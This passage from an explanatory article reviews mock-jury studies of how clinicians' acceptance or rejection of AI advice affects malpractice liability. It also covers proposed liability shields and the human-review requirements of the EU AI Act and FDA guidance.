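| What the AI did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
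| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Knowing the AI's error rate made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right unless told otherwise.

The study was about diagnosis, but two experiments have tested the same question with a drug dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician could give either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high. An AI recommended one of the doses, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. A sample of US adults then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

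Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and added German adults and German physicians. In Germany, judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, so the physicians took that role. Sorting the average ratings by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see:

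| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| | Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

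(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In 2020, the AI's support gained the physician 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose gained her only 0.68. In 2023, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29. Americans therefore cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI than about whether she had given the usual dose. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication. The pattern did replicate, but the AI's support had only about a third of its earlier effect. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the change may be due to differences in how the two studies recruited and screened participants.

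Even the physicians who refused the AI's advice did not look reckless to most participants, since all but one of the average ratings are above the midpoint of 4. Real jurors also argue with one another and hear experts from both sides, one of whom might explain why the AI's dose was a bad idea, so their verdict could differ from what an average rating suggests. And a single case about an extreme difference in dose is weak evidence of how courts will treat an ordinary choice between two antibiotics.

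### When following wrong advice is safer for the clinician

In the chemotherapy cases, one physician harmed the patient after following AI advice that turned out to be wrong. Another harmed the patient after rejecting advice that, as Tobia and colleagues read the scenarios, was right. The US participants judged the physician who followed wrong advice less harshly, at both doses. A jury like this would forgive a harmful switch more readily than a missed correction.

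If a clinician refuses a dangerous AI suggestion and the patient recovers, nobody sues, so no jury hears that she was right. Lawsuits over refused suggestions will therefore tend to involve refusals that look like mistakes.

By a rough calculation, a clinician who cared only about lawsuits could be slightly safer following an AI plan that harms more patients than her own. Suppose her plan would harm 20 of 1,000 patients and the AI's would harm 28. If every harmed patient sued, and juries decided as the participants did about the brain bleed, she would lose about 15 cases by refusing the AI's advice (73% of 20) and 14 by following it (50% of 28). She would be safer refusing if the AI's plan harmed more than about 46% more patients than hers. Most harmed patients never sue, and clinicians have better reasons than lawsuits to avoid harming people, so the real incentive to follow the AI is presumably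 weaker.

Nobody has shown that this incentive changes what clinicians prescribe. Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans because an AI flagged something they would otherwise have dismissed. That seems plausible, but the mock-jury studies measured jurors' reactions. The clinicians in Kenya who didn't follow the AI's advice complained about long answers and unavailable medicines, and there was no sign that fear of a lawsuit shaped their choices.

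A change in workflow can make mock jurors less likely to fault a radiologist who disagrees with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group again used a missed brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once with the AI's result visible, or read it alone and then again with the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of nearly 300 mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two, which is close to the 56% in the earlier study when no AI was used.

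The patient suffered the same brain damage either way, so the jurors were rewarding the procedure. That may have been reasonable if an independent first reading usually leads to better decisions. But the physicians in Everett's trial did better on final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's answer first. A hospital that adopted the double reading mainly to please juries might lose some accuracy where the AI is strong, and the second reading would take more of its radiologists' time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice helps the radiologist's defence when the AI also misses the abnormality.

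Court decisions give little guidance yet. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US malpractice law generally holds the physician responsible for negligence even when an AI was involved. But according to the National Cancer Institute, 90.7% of oncologists in Hantel's survey said that developers should bear responsibility for legal problems arising from AI, although some thought that physicians or hospitals should share it.

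The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the law to move in that direction. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It also wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data.

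If such a shield protected clinicians who followed bad advice but not those who refused good advice, it would widen the gap already seen with mock juries. In the calculation above, the clinician would lose no cases by following the AI and still lose 15 by refusing it. A shield that covered any reasonable, documented decision about an AI's suggestion would avoid this. Disclosing performance data looks more clearly useful, since it helps clinicians judge when to doubt the AI and gives jurors a reason not to treat it as infallible.

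### What the rules expect from review

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic rely on the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a human decision.

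Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. In the revised guidance, the FDA expects the software or its labelling to explain in plain language how it reaches a recommendation, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. It should also alert the clinician when relevant patient information is missing.

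The experiments only partly support relying on review in this way. Intensive care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses on the simulated ward, but they did so without looking more at the AI's explanation, which the FDA's approach depends on. A diagnostic study led by Sarah Jabbour tested explanations more directly. Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that the accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI, and that showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

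Awareness of automation bias, which the EU added, has a similarly weak record. Warnings helped in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but the students Lyell and colleagues warned still followed most false alarms. Clinicians need to be able to override a system to catch its errors, but they also need a way to recognize which suggestions to override.

Some of the information the FDA asks for could help with that. For example, a clinician who reads that the software had no recent kidney test knows what to check before accepting a dose. A general description of the algorithm is much less likely to change a decision about one patient, and a busy clinician may never open it. Penda's staff mostly chose single-paragraph answers, which leave little room for the reasoning they would need to review.
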